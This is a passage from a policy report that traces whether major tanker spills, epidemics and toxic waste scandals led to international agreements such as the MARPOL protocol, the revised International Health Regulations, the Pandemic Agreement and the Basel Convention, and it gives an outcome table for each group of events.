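MARPOL could enter into force only after ratification by 15 states that together had at least half the world's merchant tonnage. By 1976 only Jordan, Kenya and Tunisia had ratified it, with less than 1% of world tonnage between them. One major obstacle was that a state could not accept the rules on oil without also accepting those on liquid chemicals, which required facilities on shore to take in chemical waste from ships.

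In December 1976 the *Argo Merchant* ran aground off Massachusetts with 27,000 tons of oil, which threatened New England resorts and an important fishing ground. The grounding was one of several tanker accidents in or near American waters that winter. In May 1977 the United States asked IMO for stricter rules, and a conference adopted a protocol to MARPOL the following February. The protocol allowed states to accept the oil rules first and wait three years before the chemical rules applied to them. It also extended the ballast requirement to new crude oil tankers of 20,000 tonnes and above.

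The United States had made clear that it would put the new standards into its own law. IMO's history suggests that this encouraged other maritime nations to ratify, to keep their shipowners competitive. MARPOL and its protocol entered into force together on 2 October 1983, almost ten years after the original treaty was adopted. The American accidents therefore led to stricter rules and helped bring into force a treaty that had looked as if it might never take effect.

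The largest of these spills by volume came from the *Hawaiian Patriot*, which lost 95,000 tonnes of oil some 300 nautical miles off Honolulu in February 1977. It counts as a success here because it was one of the series of accidents that prompted the protocol. That classification is generous, since IMO's history names only the *Argo Merchant*, a much smaller ship that ran aground much closer to land.

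### Amoco Cadiz

In March 1978, a month after the conference and too late to have prompted the MARPOL protocol, the *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground in Brittany and spilled 223,000 tonnes of oil, which covered more than 130 beaches. MLAANZ's *Major Incidents That Changed Maritime Laws* (2025), a lawyers' newsletter, repeats a trade article's claim that the wreck led to the convention on seafarers' training. But states adopted that convention in July 1978 after years of preparation, so the wreck is very unlikely to have been its origin.

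The *Amoco Cadiz* drifted ashore after its steering failed, and the spill is more strongly linked to a 1981 amendment to the main treaty on ship safety, which required tankers to have duplicate steering controls. In 1982, 14 European maritime authorities also agreed to inspect more of the foreign ships in their ports, though their memorandum is not legally binding.

The *Amoco Cadiz* spill is coded as a binding amendment because of the steering rules. In 1984 states also adopted two protocols to raise the compensation limits, which inflation had eroded and the damage in Brittany had shown to be too low. The protocols never entered into force. Crediting them to the spill would change its code to "new treaty" but would not change the overall success rate.

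### Exxon Valdez and double hulls

The *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Alaska's Prince William Sound in March 1989. Congress had failed throughout the 1970s to agree on a comprehensive oil spill law, but it passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. The act raised penalties for spills, required emergency plans, and phased in double hulls for tankers calling at American ports. A double hull has an inner steel layer that can keep the oil in if a collision or grounding breaks the outer one.

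The United States had proposed such designs at the 1973 and 1978 conferences, and other states had rejected them each time. It now proposed them again to IMO. The oil industry objected to the cost of refitting old ships, and several governments wanted to allow other designs. A study for IMO found that one alternative, with a deck halfway up the cargo tanks, protected equally well, so the MARPOL amendment of March 1992 permits either.

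The amendment took effect 16 months later by tacit acceptance. It applied to tankers delivered from July 1996, while existing tankers had up to 30 years from delivery to comply. IMO also attributes a 1990 convention on preparing for and responding to oil spills to the *Exxon Valdez*, so the spill is coded as having led to a new treaty.

### Erika and Prestige

In December 1999 the *Erika* broke up off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of oil, according to ITOPF's *Accidental Tanker Oil Spill Statistics* (2001). The European Commission responded by proposing a phase-out of single-hull tankers from EU ports, on a schedule close to the American one, and a European compensation fund of up to €1 billion. The IMO raised the existing compensation limits by about 50% in 2000 and adopted a faster worldwide phase-out of single hulls in 2001.

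The *Prestige* sank off Galicia in north-west Spain in November 2002, spilling 63,000 tonnes of oil. The next year the EU tightened its deadlines for phasing out single-hull tankers and banned those carrying heavy oil from its ports. In December 2003 IMO again brought the worldwide deadlines forward, to 2010 for most of the remaining ships. States had created the Supplementary Fund by protocol in May 2003, which made a separate European fund unnecessary. Work on the protocol began after the *Erika* spill, and the *Prestige* spill added urgency, so both spills are coded as having led to a new treaty.

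### Location or the threat of unilateral rules

Matejova (2023) argues in *Silver Linings* that a spill's location helps explain its political effect. The *Torrey Canyon* polluted 40 holiday beaches and wildlife sites in an area where tourism was worth about £100 million a year. Earlier spills, including the *Argo Merchant*, had not been enough to get a federal law through the US Congress, but the *Exxon Valdez* spoiled a landscape that many Americans thought of as their last wilderness.

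Location clearly matters to some extent. Few voters would have seen the oil from the *ABT Summer* or the *Odyssey*, which both sank far out in the Atlantic. The *Exxon Valdez* lost a sixth as much oil as the *Amoco Cadiz* but affected much more coast, 1,700 km against about 400 km according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Major Oil Spills*.

But Matejova chose her cases from the most influential spills, so they cannot show how often a spill in a prized location leads to new rules. She also counts at least 38 major tanker spills, mine leaks and nuclear disasters in rich countries since 1900, only a handful of which drew notable public protest. Several large spills in ITOPF's table, including the *Haven* at Genoa in 1991 and the *Sea Empress* in Wales in 1996, polluted well-known European coasts but led to no known treaty.

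Galicia has had three large tanker spills. The *Urquiola* lost 100,000 tonnes there in 1976 and the *Aegean Sea* 74,000 in 1992, but only the *Prestige* in 2002, the smallest of the three spills, is known to have changed international law. By then the EU had a policy on ship safety and had shown after the *Erika* spill three years earlier that it would legislate alone. European governments were also already impatient.

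The history of double hulls supports the same conclusion. The United States asked the same organization for much the same rule three times, and succeeded only after passing its own law. Shipowners who wanted to keep trading with America then had to buy double-hulled ships anyway, so a worldwide rule cost them less and also bound their competitors.

Unilateral rules therefore seem to explain the later changes better than location alone, but the two are connected. The United States and the EU threatened to act because oil had reached their own shores, and the threats worked because few tanker owners could give up both markets. Angola or Tobago could not have exerted the same pressure. The 1969 conventions that followed the *Torrey Canyon* spill are an exception, since they didn't depend on such a threat. Britain's experience had shown that existing law left victims without a reliable remedy,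 and any other coastal state could be next.

### Offshore drilling

The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 people. The well below it released more than 400,000 tonnes of oil, far more than any tanker spill, and polluted the coast of the United States, which had forced through double-hull rules for tankers 20 years earlier. There is still no global convention on the safety of offshore drilling or on compensation for its accidents. After oil from an Australian well reached its waters in 2009, Indonesia asked IMO to consider a convention on liability, but other governments preferred regional or bilateral agreements.

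The main difference is probably that tankers, unlike wells, move between countries. The United States already controlled who could drill in its waters and could pursue BP in its own courts, so it had little need for other governments. An earlier American blowout, off Santa Barbara in 1969, also mainly changed domestic law. Matejova links the blowout to the National Environmental Policy Act and the first Earth Day.

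In 2013, eight Arctic states signed a binding agreement on responding to oil spills. The Deepwater Horizon spill was part of the background, but the more direct reason was the prospect of more shipping and drilling in the Arctic. This report codes the spill as having produced no agreement, although the Arctic agreement would count under a looser reading of the tracing test.

### Old tankers with doubtful insurance

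Tanker spills have become much rarer. ITOPF counted about 79 spills a year of seven tonnes or more in the 1970s and about seven a year in the 2020s, even though the oil trade has grown. But six spills in 2024 exceeded 700 tonnes, the most in any year since 1997. In December 2024 a storm wrecked two Russian tankers, both more than 50 years old, near the Kerch Strait.

Sanctions on Russia, Iran and Venezuela have encouraged the growth of a "shadow fleet" of ageing tankers whose owners are hard to identify and whose insurance may be worthless. If such a ship causes a spill and its insurer does not pay, the 1992 Fund has to cover the owner's share as well, with money from oil importers that follow the rules. After a barge called the *Gulfstream* overturned off Tobago in February 2024, investigators struggled to establish who owned or insured it. The fund levied £10 million for that spill.

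IMO's main response, a December 2023 resolution, urges flag states to enforce safety and insurance rules and port states to inspect suspect ships more closely, but it creates no legal duties. In November 2025, delegations to the compensation funds were still deeply concerned about the fleet's expansion, according to Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds*. The funds' director urged states to follow the resolution and check insurance certificates. The existing conventions already require valid insurance, so a new treaty might add little unless states enforced it better.

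### The outcomes

Three of the 20 largest tanker spills (15%) led to binding agreements. Excluding the *Hawaiian Patriot* would lower the rate to 10%, and adding the *Prestige*, the 21st largest, would raise it to 19%. The rate is far lower among the 480 tanker spills of more than 700 tonnes that ITOPF has recorded since 1970. The six discussed here that led to binding agreements make up just over 1% of them. These figures could be slightly too low, because other spills may have prompted technical amendments that histories rarely mention.

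| Rank | Spill | Tonnes | Main international result | Outcome code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Atlantic Empress, 1979 | 287,000 | None traced | No agreement |
| 2 | ABT Summer, 1991 | 260,000 | None traced | No agreement |
| 3 | Castillo de Bellver, 1983 | 252,000 | None traced | No agreement |
| 4 | Amoco Cadiz, 1978 | 223,000 | Steering rules for tankers, 1981 | Binding amendment |
| 5 | Haven, 1991 | 144,000 | None traced | No agreement |
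| 6 | Odyssey, 1988 | 132,000 | None traced | No agreement |
| 7 | Torrey Canyon, 1967 | 119,000 | Conventions of 1969 and 1971; MARPOL, 1973 | New treaty |
| 8 | Sea Star, 1972 | 115,000 | None traced | No agreement |
| 9 | Sanchi, 2018 | 113,000 | None traced; window open until 2028 | No agreement |
| 10 | Irenes Serenade, 1980 | 100,000 | None traced | No agreement |
| 11 | Urquiola, 1976 | 100,000 | None traced | No agreement |
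| 12 | Hawaiian Patriot, 1977 | 95,000 | MARPOL Protocol, 1978 (shared) | New treaty |
| 13 | Independenta, 1979 | 95,000 | None traced | No agreement |
| 14 | Jakob Maersk, 1975 | 88,000 | None traced | No agreement |
| 15 | Braer, 1993 | 85,000 | None traced | No agreement |
| 16 | Aegean Sea, 1992 | 74,000 | None traced | No agreement |
| 17 | Sea Empress, 1996 | 72,000 | None traced | No agreement |
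| 18 | Khark 5, 1989 | 70,000 | None traced | No agreement |
| 19 | Nova, 1985 | 70,000 | None traced | No agreement |
| 20 | Katina P, 1992 | 67,000 | None traced | No agreement |

The events below fall outside ITOPF's top 20. Most of them are well known because new rules followed, so the main count excludes them.

| Event | Main international result | Outcome code |
|---|---|---|
| Santa Barbara blowout, 1969 | None traced; new American laws | No agreement |
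| Argo Merchant, 1976 | MARPOL Protocol, 1978 (shared) | New treaty |
| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | Preparedness convention, 1990; double hulls, 1992 | New treaty |
| Erika, 1999 | Higher compensation limits, 2000; faster phase-out, 2001; Supplementary Fund, 2003 (shared) | New treaty |
| Prestige, 2002 | Supplementary Fund, 2003 (shared); faster phase-out, 2003 | New treaty |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | No global convention on drilling | No agreement |

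## Epidemics

Governments began negotiating over cholera in 1851 and took 41 years to agree on a convention that lasted. Cholera, a bacterial disease that spreads mainly through contaminated water, reached western Europe from Asia in 1831 and returned in the late 1840s. Mediterranean ports responded with quarantines, which could hold a ship and its cargo for weeks. Each port set its own rules, so a captain could not know in advance how long the delay would be.

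In July 1851, delegates from 12 states met in Paris for the first International Sanitary Conference. Each government sent a diplomat and a physician, who voted separately and sometimes on opposite sides. The delegates could not agree on how cholera spread. British delegates blamed filth and bad air, which would have made quarantine useless. Several Mediterranean governments thought that people carried the disease and wanted to keep their quarantines. These views also matched commercial interests, since Britain had the largest merchant fleet and lost the most from delays.

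After six months the conference approved a convention with 137 articles of regulations, but only France, Portugal and Sardinia ratified it. The delegates had voted on a question that scientists and governments had not yet settled, and a government that thought quarantine useless, or the new rules too lax, had little reason to accept the result.

### Why the cholera convention came in 1892

Five more conferences, held between 1859 and 1885, also failed to produce a lasting convention. One met in Constantinople in 1866, after pilgrims returning from Mecca had carried cholera to Egypt and ships had taken it on to Europe. Most delegates accepted that people spread the disease, but they did not agree on a treaty. The Suez Canal, which opened in 1869, shortened the voyage from India. Most ships using it were British, so any quarantine at Suez would fall mainly on British trade.

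The German bacteriologist Robert Koch identified the cholera bacterium in 1883–84, after an epidemic in Egypt. His discovery did not by itself end the dispute between Britain and France over ships in the Suez Canal. Koch was a delegate at the Rome conference in 1885, but the two countries still clashed, and the conference broke up without a convention.

In January 1892, states meeting in Venice signed a convention far narrower than the one of 1851. It covered only cholera, and only ships travelling west through the Suez Canal. Officials sorted these ships into healthy, suspect and infected. A healthy ship could pass freely, while an infected one had to stop so that the sick could be isolated and the ship disinfected. Ships could also pass through without contact with the shore, which met Britain's main objection. Most ships now lost hours rather than weeks, so the trading states gave up much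 less by agreeing.

Cholera killed more than 8,000 people in Hamburg in 1892. In 1893, a conference in Dresden adopted a second international sanitary convention, which required states to tell each other about outbreaks and limited the restrictions they could put on travellers and goods from an infected area.

### Plague, influenza and HIV

Plague appeared in Bombay in September 1896, and European governments feared that ships and pilgrims would bring it west. Another conference in Venice adopted a plague convention in March 1897. The delegates could work quickly because they were extending the existing cholera system to plague. Britain, which ruled India, had a strong reason to agree because other countries were already restricting Indian goods and might otherwise have gone further.

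In 1903 states merged the conventions of the previous decade into one text of 184 articles. Four years later they agreed to create a health office in Paris, which gave the conferences a permanent organization for the first time.

The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people and produced no treaty. When states revised the sanitary convention in 1926, they added typhus and smallpox but not influenza. The conventions worked by stopping infected ships and travellers, which was of little use against a disease that spread quickly through the air and had already reached almost every country. The war also overshadowed the pandemic, and governments had no vaccine or drug to share.

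HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, has killed more than 40 million people since doctors described the first cases in 1981. Health ministers from most of the world adopted a declaration on AIDS prevention in London in 1988, but it was not binding. WHO never added AIDS to its list of diseases that states had to report. Many governments instead barred people with HIV from entering, as the United States did from 1987 until 2010.

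The high price of AIDS drugs in Africa led members of the World Trade Organization to agree in 2005 to amend their treaty rules on patents, so that countries could make cheap copies of medicines for export to states unable to produce them. The tally excludes this amendment because it came 24 years after the first AIDS cases. It would count if the window started instead in the late 1990s, when effective drugs existed but few Africans could afford them.

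### The International Health Regulations and SARS

WHO, founded in 1948, replaced the old conventions with a single set of rules in 1951 and renamed them the International Health Regulations in 1969. WHO's constitution lets the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of its member states, adopt regulations that bind every member except those that reject them or enter a reservation by a deadline. A government that does nothing is bound, much as under IMO's tacit acceptance.

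By the 1990s the Regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Governments often failed to report even these, because neighbours responded by restricting trade and travel far more than the rules allowed. Peru lost seafood exports after cholera broke out there in 1991. In 1994 a plague outbreak in the Indian city of Surat led other countries to cancel flights and refuse Indian goods. The Assembly ordered a revision in May 1995, while doctors in Zaire were investigating an outbreak of Ebola, a disease the Regulations did not mention. Eight years later the revision still had no final text.

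SARS, a new respiratory disease, emerged in southern China in November 2002. Chinese authorities did not tell WHO about it until the following February, and the International Health Regulations did not require them to do so sooner. By July 2003 SARS had infected about 8,000 people in almost 30 countries or territories and killed nearly 800. WHO had advised travellers to avoid several affected places, although the Regulations gave it no clear authority for this. In May 2003 the World Health Assembly set up a group of governments to finish revising the Regulations, and it adopted the new text two years later.

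The 2005 Regulations, which entered into force in June 2007, cover any event that could spread disease across borders, including chemical and radiation accidents. A government must assess an event and notify WHO within 24 hours if it may be an international emergency. WHO can use information from journalists, doctors and other unofficial sources, and ask a government to confirm or deny it. The Director-General can declare an emergency without the affected state's consent and recommend what other states should do. Each state must also build up its ability to detect outbreaks.

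Some of these ideas predated SARS. Before 2003, the drafters were already working on broader reporting, and WHO was following unofficial reports in practice. But SARS exposed gaps in the old list of diseases and showed how much a government's silence could harm its neighbours, and it turned a slow technical project into an urgent negotiation. It therefore counts as having led to a binding amendment. The Surat outbreak also contributed, but it came ten years and eight months before the new text, just outside the window.

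The Regulations have no penalties. WHO's emergency recommendations are also only advice, so a country that reports an outbreak still risks the trade and travel restrictions that discouraged reporting before 2005. When WHO declared the Ebola emergency of May 2026, it urged other countries not to close their borders but could not make them comply.

### Emergencies without new binding rules

WHO has declared nine international health emergencies since 2009, for six diseases. Each emergency led to decisions about money, vaccines or staff. Routine World Health Assembly resolutions on an outbreak do not count as soft law here, because if they did, nearly every emergency would count as having produced soft law.

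The first was swine flu in April 2009. Rich countries had reserved most of the vaccine in advance, and in 2011 the World Health Assembly adopted a framework on sharing influenza viruses and the vaccines made from them. Negotiations had begun in 2007, after Indonesia stopped sending samples of bird flu because it expected that it couldn't afford the vaccines made from them. Swine flu helped bring the talks to an end, so it is coded as having led to soft law. The framework is voluntary for states, but manufacturers sign binding contracts with WHO under it.

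WHO declared an emergency over polio in May 2014 and one over Zika, a virus that can cause birth defects, in February 2016. Neither is known to have produced an agreement.

The West African Ebola epidemic's failure to produce a binding agreement is much more surprising. It infected more than 28,600 people and killed over 11,000, mainly in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, according to the WHO figures in Axadle's *DRC’s Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains its response*. A few infected travellers reached Europe and the United States. In September 2014 the UN Security Council called the epidemic a threat to international peace and security. WHO had declared an emergency only in August, and The Option Space notes that the agency was criticized for the delay.

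The 2005 Regulations already required states to detect and report this kind of outbreak, but many had not built the capacity to do so, and dozens restricted travel despite WHO's advice. The usual conclusion was therefore that governments needed to follow the Regulations and pay for better health systems. WHO gained an emergency fund and a new emergencies department, and from 2016 it arranged outside evaluations of preparedness in countries that agreed to take part. The epidemic is coded as producing soft law because of these evaluations, which is a generous reading, as it was for the guidelines after Three Mile Island.

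Another result was the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent body that reports on the world's readiness for health emergencies. In May 2026 the board concluded that the world was still not meaningfully safer a decade after the epidemic, according to The National's *WHO warns world is not keeping up with risk of 'worse' pandemic* (2026). This suggests that the voluntary measures were insufficient, but a treaty might not have done better, since states had already failed to carry out binding duties.

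WHO declared the Ebola epidemic in eastern Congo an emergency in July 2019. The epidemic killed 2,299 people and led to no known agreement. WHO also declared mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, an emergency in 2022 and again in 2024. The National's *Global health exposed as deadly viruses continue to spread, report finds* (2026) says mpox has spread to more than 82 countries, but neither declaration is known to have produced an agreement.

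The Ebola emergency of May 2026 was the first that a WHO Director-General declared before convening a committee of experts (WHO, 2026). It has not led to an agreement so far.

### COVID-19 and the amendments of 2024

COVID-19 led to two binding texts. Governments reported about seven million deaths, and the true number is probably at least twice as high. In December 2021, WHO's members agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty. They also began separate talks to amend the International Health Regulations.

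The World Health Assembly adopted amendments to the International Health Regulations on 1 June 2024. They create a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", for a disease that is spreading widely, threatens to overwhelm health systems, seriously disrupts societies and needs a stronger joint response. Each state must name an authority to oversee how it applies the Regulations. The amendments also set up a committee of states to promote compliance and a mechanism to help poorer countries find money, although no state has to contribute a fixed amount.

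The 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations entered into force for most states on 19 September 2025. The United States rejected them that July, arguing that they threatened its sovereignty, and Italy said it would do the same. In Canada they took effect only on 19 May 2026, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article in Rebel News, a partisan Canadian outlet critical of the agreement. WHO has already applied the new rules: when it declared the 2026 Ebola emergency, it also considered whether the outbreak was a pandemic emergency and decided that it was not.

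The amendments came about two months before the end of the ten-year window for the West African Ebola emergency. They are not counted as a result of that emergency because they were negotiated in response to COVID-19, though some of the weaknesses they address had been known since 2014.

### What the Pandemic Agreement requires

The pandemic treaty talks missed their first deadline in May 2024. A year later, Slovakia called for a vote in a committee of the World Health Assembly. 124 states voted in favour, none voted against, and 11 abstained, including Italy, Poland and Russia. The United States did not take part. The full Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement by consensus the next day, 20 May 2025.

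The agreement requires each party to strengthen its disease surveillance and health services, take steps against infections that pass from animals to people, and train and protect health workers. Parties must also promote medicine production in more regions and encourage technology transfer to manufacturers there. Many of these duties apply only "as appropriate" or in line with national law, and technology transfer must be on mutually agreed terms.

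The agreement's most specific promise is that in a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they make, as they make them. They would donate at least half of that share and sell the rest at affordable prices. This promise would not have applied to the 2026 Ebola outbreak even if the agreement had been in force, because WHO did not classify the outbreak as a pandemic emergency.

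Governments keep control of their own health policy. The agreement states that WHO cannot order a country to impose lockdowns or vaccination mandates, an issue critics had often raised during the negotiations. WHO also cannot make a government close or open its borders.

### The unfinished annex

The annex that states put off in 2025 would set the terms on which countries quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and in return receive part of what companies make from them. The Assembly asked for a text by May 2026, but negotiators missed that deadline and asked for another year. According to a copy of WHO's announcement in Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026), countries need a finished annex before they can proceed with signature and ratification.

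A ninth round of talks on the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex ended on 13 November 2026, again without a final text. States recommitted to finishing in time for the Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Three more rounds will follow in January, February and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Because the annex was unfinished, no state could sign the agreement 18 months after its adoption. Once the annex is finished, 60 states must still ratify the agreement before it enters into force.

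One major dispute is over whether users can access pathogens' genetic sequences anonymously. Developed countries want this, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Developing countries object that nobody could then identify the companies that had used a sequence and make them share the benefits. There is a real case for open access, since researchers began designing COVID-19 vaccines within days of the first genome's publication. But the developing countries' worry is also reasonable, since they shared data during the pandemic and then waited months for vaccines that rich countries had already bought.

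States also disagree about which pathogens the system should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an article for the advocacy group Third World Network, reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush the September round, given the stakes. At the time, Ebola was killing more than 1,000 people a month in Congo. When the November round began, WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, again urged states to finish, but a second disaster has not yet led them to agree on how to divide the costs and benefits.

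### The American withdrawal

The United States says its withdrawal from WHO took effect on 22 January 2026, Rebel News reports. Future amendments to the Regulations will no longer bind it by default, because that procedure applies to members. It is less clear whether the 2005 text still binds the United States. The country also has no vote in the Assembly that must adopt the annex.

American manufacturers could still sign contracts with WHO, because the contracts would bind them whether or not their government is a member. But the agreement would not require the United States to encourage them or to let the doses leave the country. That could matter a great deal in a pandemic, as American companies developed two of the most widely used COVID-19 vaccines. WHO has also lost its largest donor, which makes both texts harder to carry out.

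### The outcomes

One of the nine emergencies (11%), COVID-19, has led to a binding agreement. It would still count if the Pandemic Agreement never opened for signature, because the 2024 amendments are in force, but its code would then arguably be too generous. Adding SARS would raise the rate to two in ten (20%). The rate could also rise with time, because five of the nine windows are still open. None of the four emergencies whose windows have closed led to a binding agreement.

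| Emergency | Main international result | Outcome code |
|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, 2009 | Framework on sharing influenza viruses, 2011 | Soft law |
| Polio, 2014 | None traced | No agreement |
| Ebola in West Africa, 2014 | Voluntary evaluations of preparedness, from 2016 | Soft law |
| Zika, 2016 | None traced | No agreement |
| Ebola in eastern Congo, 2019 | None traced; window open until 2029 | No agreement |
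| COVID-19, 2020 | Amended Regulations, 2024; Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | New treaty |
| Mpox, 2022 | None traced; window open until 2032 | No agreement |
| Mpox, 2024 | None traced; window open until 2034 | No agreement |
| Ebola in Congo and Uganda, 2026 | None so far; window open until 2036 | No agreement |

The earlier epidemics below do not come from an independent list, and several are well known because a convention followed, so they cannot show how often epidemics lead to treaties. The cholera epidemic of the late 1840s counts as having produced a new treaty only because the tally includes treaties that were adopted, even if they were not ratified.

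| Event before 2009 | Main international result | Outcome code |
|---|---|---|
| Cholera in Europe, 1831 | None traced | No agreement |
| Cholera in Europe, late 1840s | Convention that only three states ratified | New treaty |
| Cholera in Egypt and Europe, 1865 | Conclusions of the Constantinople conference, 1866 | Soft law |
| Cholera in Egypt, 1883 | Venice convention, 1892 | New treaty |
| Cholera in Hamburg, 1892 | Dresden convention, 1893 | New treaty |
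| Plague in Bombay, 1896 | Venice convention, 1897; merged text, 1903 | New treaty |
| Influenza, 1918 | None traced | No agreement |
| HIV, 1981 | London Declaration, 1988; patent amendment, 2005 (too late to count) | Soft law |
| Plague in Surat, 1994 | None within ten years; revised Regulations, 2005 | No agreement |
| SARS, 2003 | Revised Regulations, 2005 | Binding amendment |

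## Toxic waste, mercury and chemical accidents

In September 1982 a contractor removed 41 barrels of dioxin-contaminated waste from a wrecked chemical plant at Seveso, near Milan. The barrels disappeared until May 1983, when they turned up in a disused abattoir in northern France, as Allen recounts in a history of the accident. At the time, West Germany was the only one of the European Community's ten members with its own rules on importing and exporting dangerous waste, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *EC nations may try to halt dumping of toxic waste*.

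The Community was already preparing a law on cross-border shipments, and one of its officials said the barrels had made the matter urgent. Governments adopted the law in December 1984. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, also began writing binding rules for its members. Harjula (2006), in *Hazardous Waste*, calls the missing barrels the starting point of the OECD's work, which provided a foundation for the Basel Convention of 1989, the main treaty on the waste trade.

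Stricter rules also made disposal more expensive in rich countries. Sending waste to a developing country could cost a tenth or even a twentieth as much, according to Myslicki's *From Cairo to Basel*.

### The Khian Sea and Koko

The freighter *Khian Sea* left Philadelphia in September 1986 with almost 15,000 tons of ash from the city's rubbish incinerators. The Bahamas refused the cargo, as did one port after another. The Seattle Times' *Garbage ash that nobody wanted* (2000) describes how the ship's papers changed the cargo from "incinerator ash" to "general cargo", then to "bulk construction material", and, by the time the ship reached Haiti on 31 December 1987, to "top soil fertilizer".

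The crew unloaded 4,000 tons of ash on a Haitian beach. The government ordered them to take it back, but they sailed without it. In November 1988 the ship arrived in Singapore under another name and with empty holds. Its captain later admitted in court that the ship had dumped the rest of the ash in the Atlantic and Indian oceans.

The ash may not have been very dangerous. According to Jaffe's *Garbage Barge (Khian Sea)*, an analysis for Greenpeace found heavy metals and dioxin in the ash, but American federal and state agencies tested the pile in Haiti and ruled it non-hazardous.

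The waste at Koko, a small port in the Niger Delta, was worse. In 1988 Nigerian authorities found more than 2,000 drums from Italy in a farmer's yard there. The Environment & Society Portal reports that they contained asbestos and PCBs (toxic industrial chemicals), and that leaks made several villagers seriously ill. Nigeria seized an Italian ship and withdrew its ambassador. Italy took the waste back, but people in Manfredonia went on strike for weeks to keep out one of the ships carrying it, and no port accepted that ship until April 1989.

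### What the scandals contributed

Negotiations for the Basel Convention had already begun when Koko became news in 1988, so Koko can't have been the convention's origin. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) started work on voluntary guidelines for hazardous waste in 1982, and experts finished them in Cairo in 1985. In June 1987 UNEP's Governing Council approved these Cairo Guidelines and ordered talks on a convention, following a proposal by Switzerland and Hungary.

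The Cairo Guidelines already called for controls on shipments, a duty to take waste back, and help for developing countries. Myslicki matches their provisions to 11 of the convention's first 12 articles. The drafters took much of the technical detail from an OECD agreement that was almost ready when the OECD put it on hold in December 1987. Much of the treaty's content existed before the best-known event, just as the IAEA guidelines existed before Chernobyl.

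The African protest also started before Koko became public. Ministers of the Organization of African Unity (OAU), meeting on 19–23 May 1988, declared dumping "a crime against Africa and the African people" in *Dumping of Nuclear and Industrial Wastes in Africa* (1988). They also told African governments that had made disposal deals to cancel them. A Nigerian newspaper began reporting on Koko on 5 June, according to *The Contribution of Cartoonists to Environmental Debates in Nigeria* (Ladapo, 2013).

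The scandals still pass the tracing test. In *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes*, Kummer Peiry, writing as head of the convention's secretariat, says that states adopted it in response to a public outcry over toxic waste found in Africa and elsewhere. Only 24 states attended the organizational meeting in October 1987, but almost 80 attended the last session. In *Hazardous Waste Trade, North and South*, Olsen and Princen call Koko a catalyst for the negotiations, which seems right if it doesn't mean that Koko started them.

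The Seveso barrels, the *Khian Sea* and Koko therefore each count as having led to a new treaty. The case is weakest for the *Khian Sea*, although the Basel Convention covers ash from household waste even when the ash is not classed as hazardous.

### A ban or controls

Many developing countries, led by the OAU's members, wanted to ban all cross-border movements of hazardous waste. Industrialized countries wanted controls instead, and were especially keen to keep trading recyclable waste. UNEP also opposed a complete ban, because the safest disposal plant is sometimes in another country. Most of the international waste trade at the time was between industrialized countries.

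This was a reasonable argument for trade between countries with good facilities. But controls rely on the importing state's officials, who may lack expertise or take bribes. In Haiti, the *Khian Sea*'s operators had a contract with two brothers of a corrupt colonel.

The dispute almost ended the talks. African ministers and a few Western governments disagreed openly at a meeting in Dakar in January 1989, and the next negotiating session produced no new draft. UNEP's head called informal talks in early March to save the conference. On 22 March, 116 states meeting in Basel adopted the convention unanimously, but African states thought it too weak and none signed it that day. West Germany, the United States, Britain and Japan did not sign either, because they thought it too strong.

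Greenpeace had suggested a compromise under which the parties would regularly reconsider a ban. The Basel Convention entered into force in May 1992. African states had adopted their own treaty in 1991, the Bamako Convention, which bans all imports of hazardous waste into Africa. According to Environment & Society Portal's *Waste Governance*, it is still not really applied across the continent.

### How prior consent works

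The convention's main safeguard is prior informed consent, set out in Article 6 (InforMEA, *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes*). Suppose a Brazilian factory wants to send used solvents by road through Argentina to a disposal plant in Chile.

1. Brazil notifies the Argentine and Chilean authorities in writing, or makes the factory do so, and describes the waste and the planned journey.
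2. Chile replies in writing. It can consent, set conditions, refuse or ask for more information.
3. Argentina has 60 days to reply. Its written consent is also necessary, unless it has waived that right in advance, in which case silence lets the shipment through.
4. Brazil allows the lorry to leave only after it has confirmation of Chile's consent and of a contract requiring the plant to manage the waste soundly.
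5. Everyone who takes charge of the waste signs a document that travels with it. The plant reports when it has received the waste and again when it has disposed of it.

Under the Basel Convention, if a Brazilian factory exports waste solvents and the disposal contract falls through, Brazil must ensure that the factory takes them back unless another environmentally sound solution can be arranged within 90 days. The limit is 30 days if the factory shipped them illegally, for example by lying to obtain consent. Parties may not trade waste with countries outside the convention unless a separate agreement sets standards that are at least as environmentally sound.

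These rules would have barred the *Khian Sea* from unloading ash as fertilizer and would have required the United States, if it had been a party, to arrange the ash's return. But false papers can still deceive a customs officer, and the procedure does little for a government with nobody to check them.

### The Ban Amendment

By early 1994 more than 100 countries had banned imports of hazardous waste under their own laws (Chasek, 2023, *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes*). Developing countries pressed for a matching ban on exports. The Basel Convention's parties agreed to one in March 1994 and adopted it as a formal amendment in September 1995. It prohibits OECD members, EU members and Liechtenstein from sending hazardous waste to countries outside that group for disposal or recycling.

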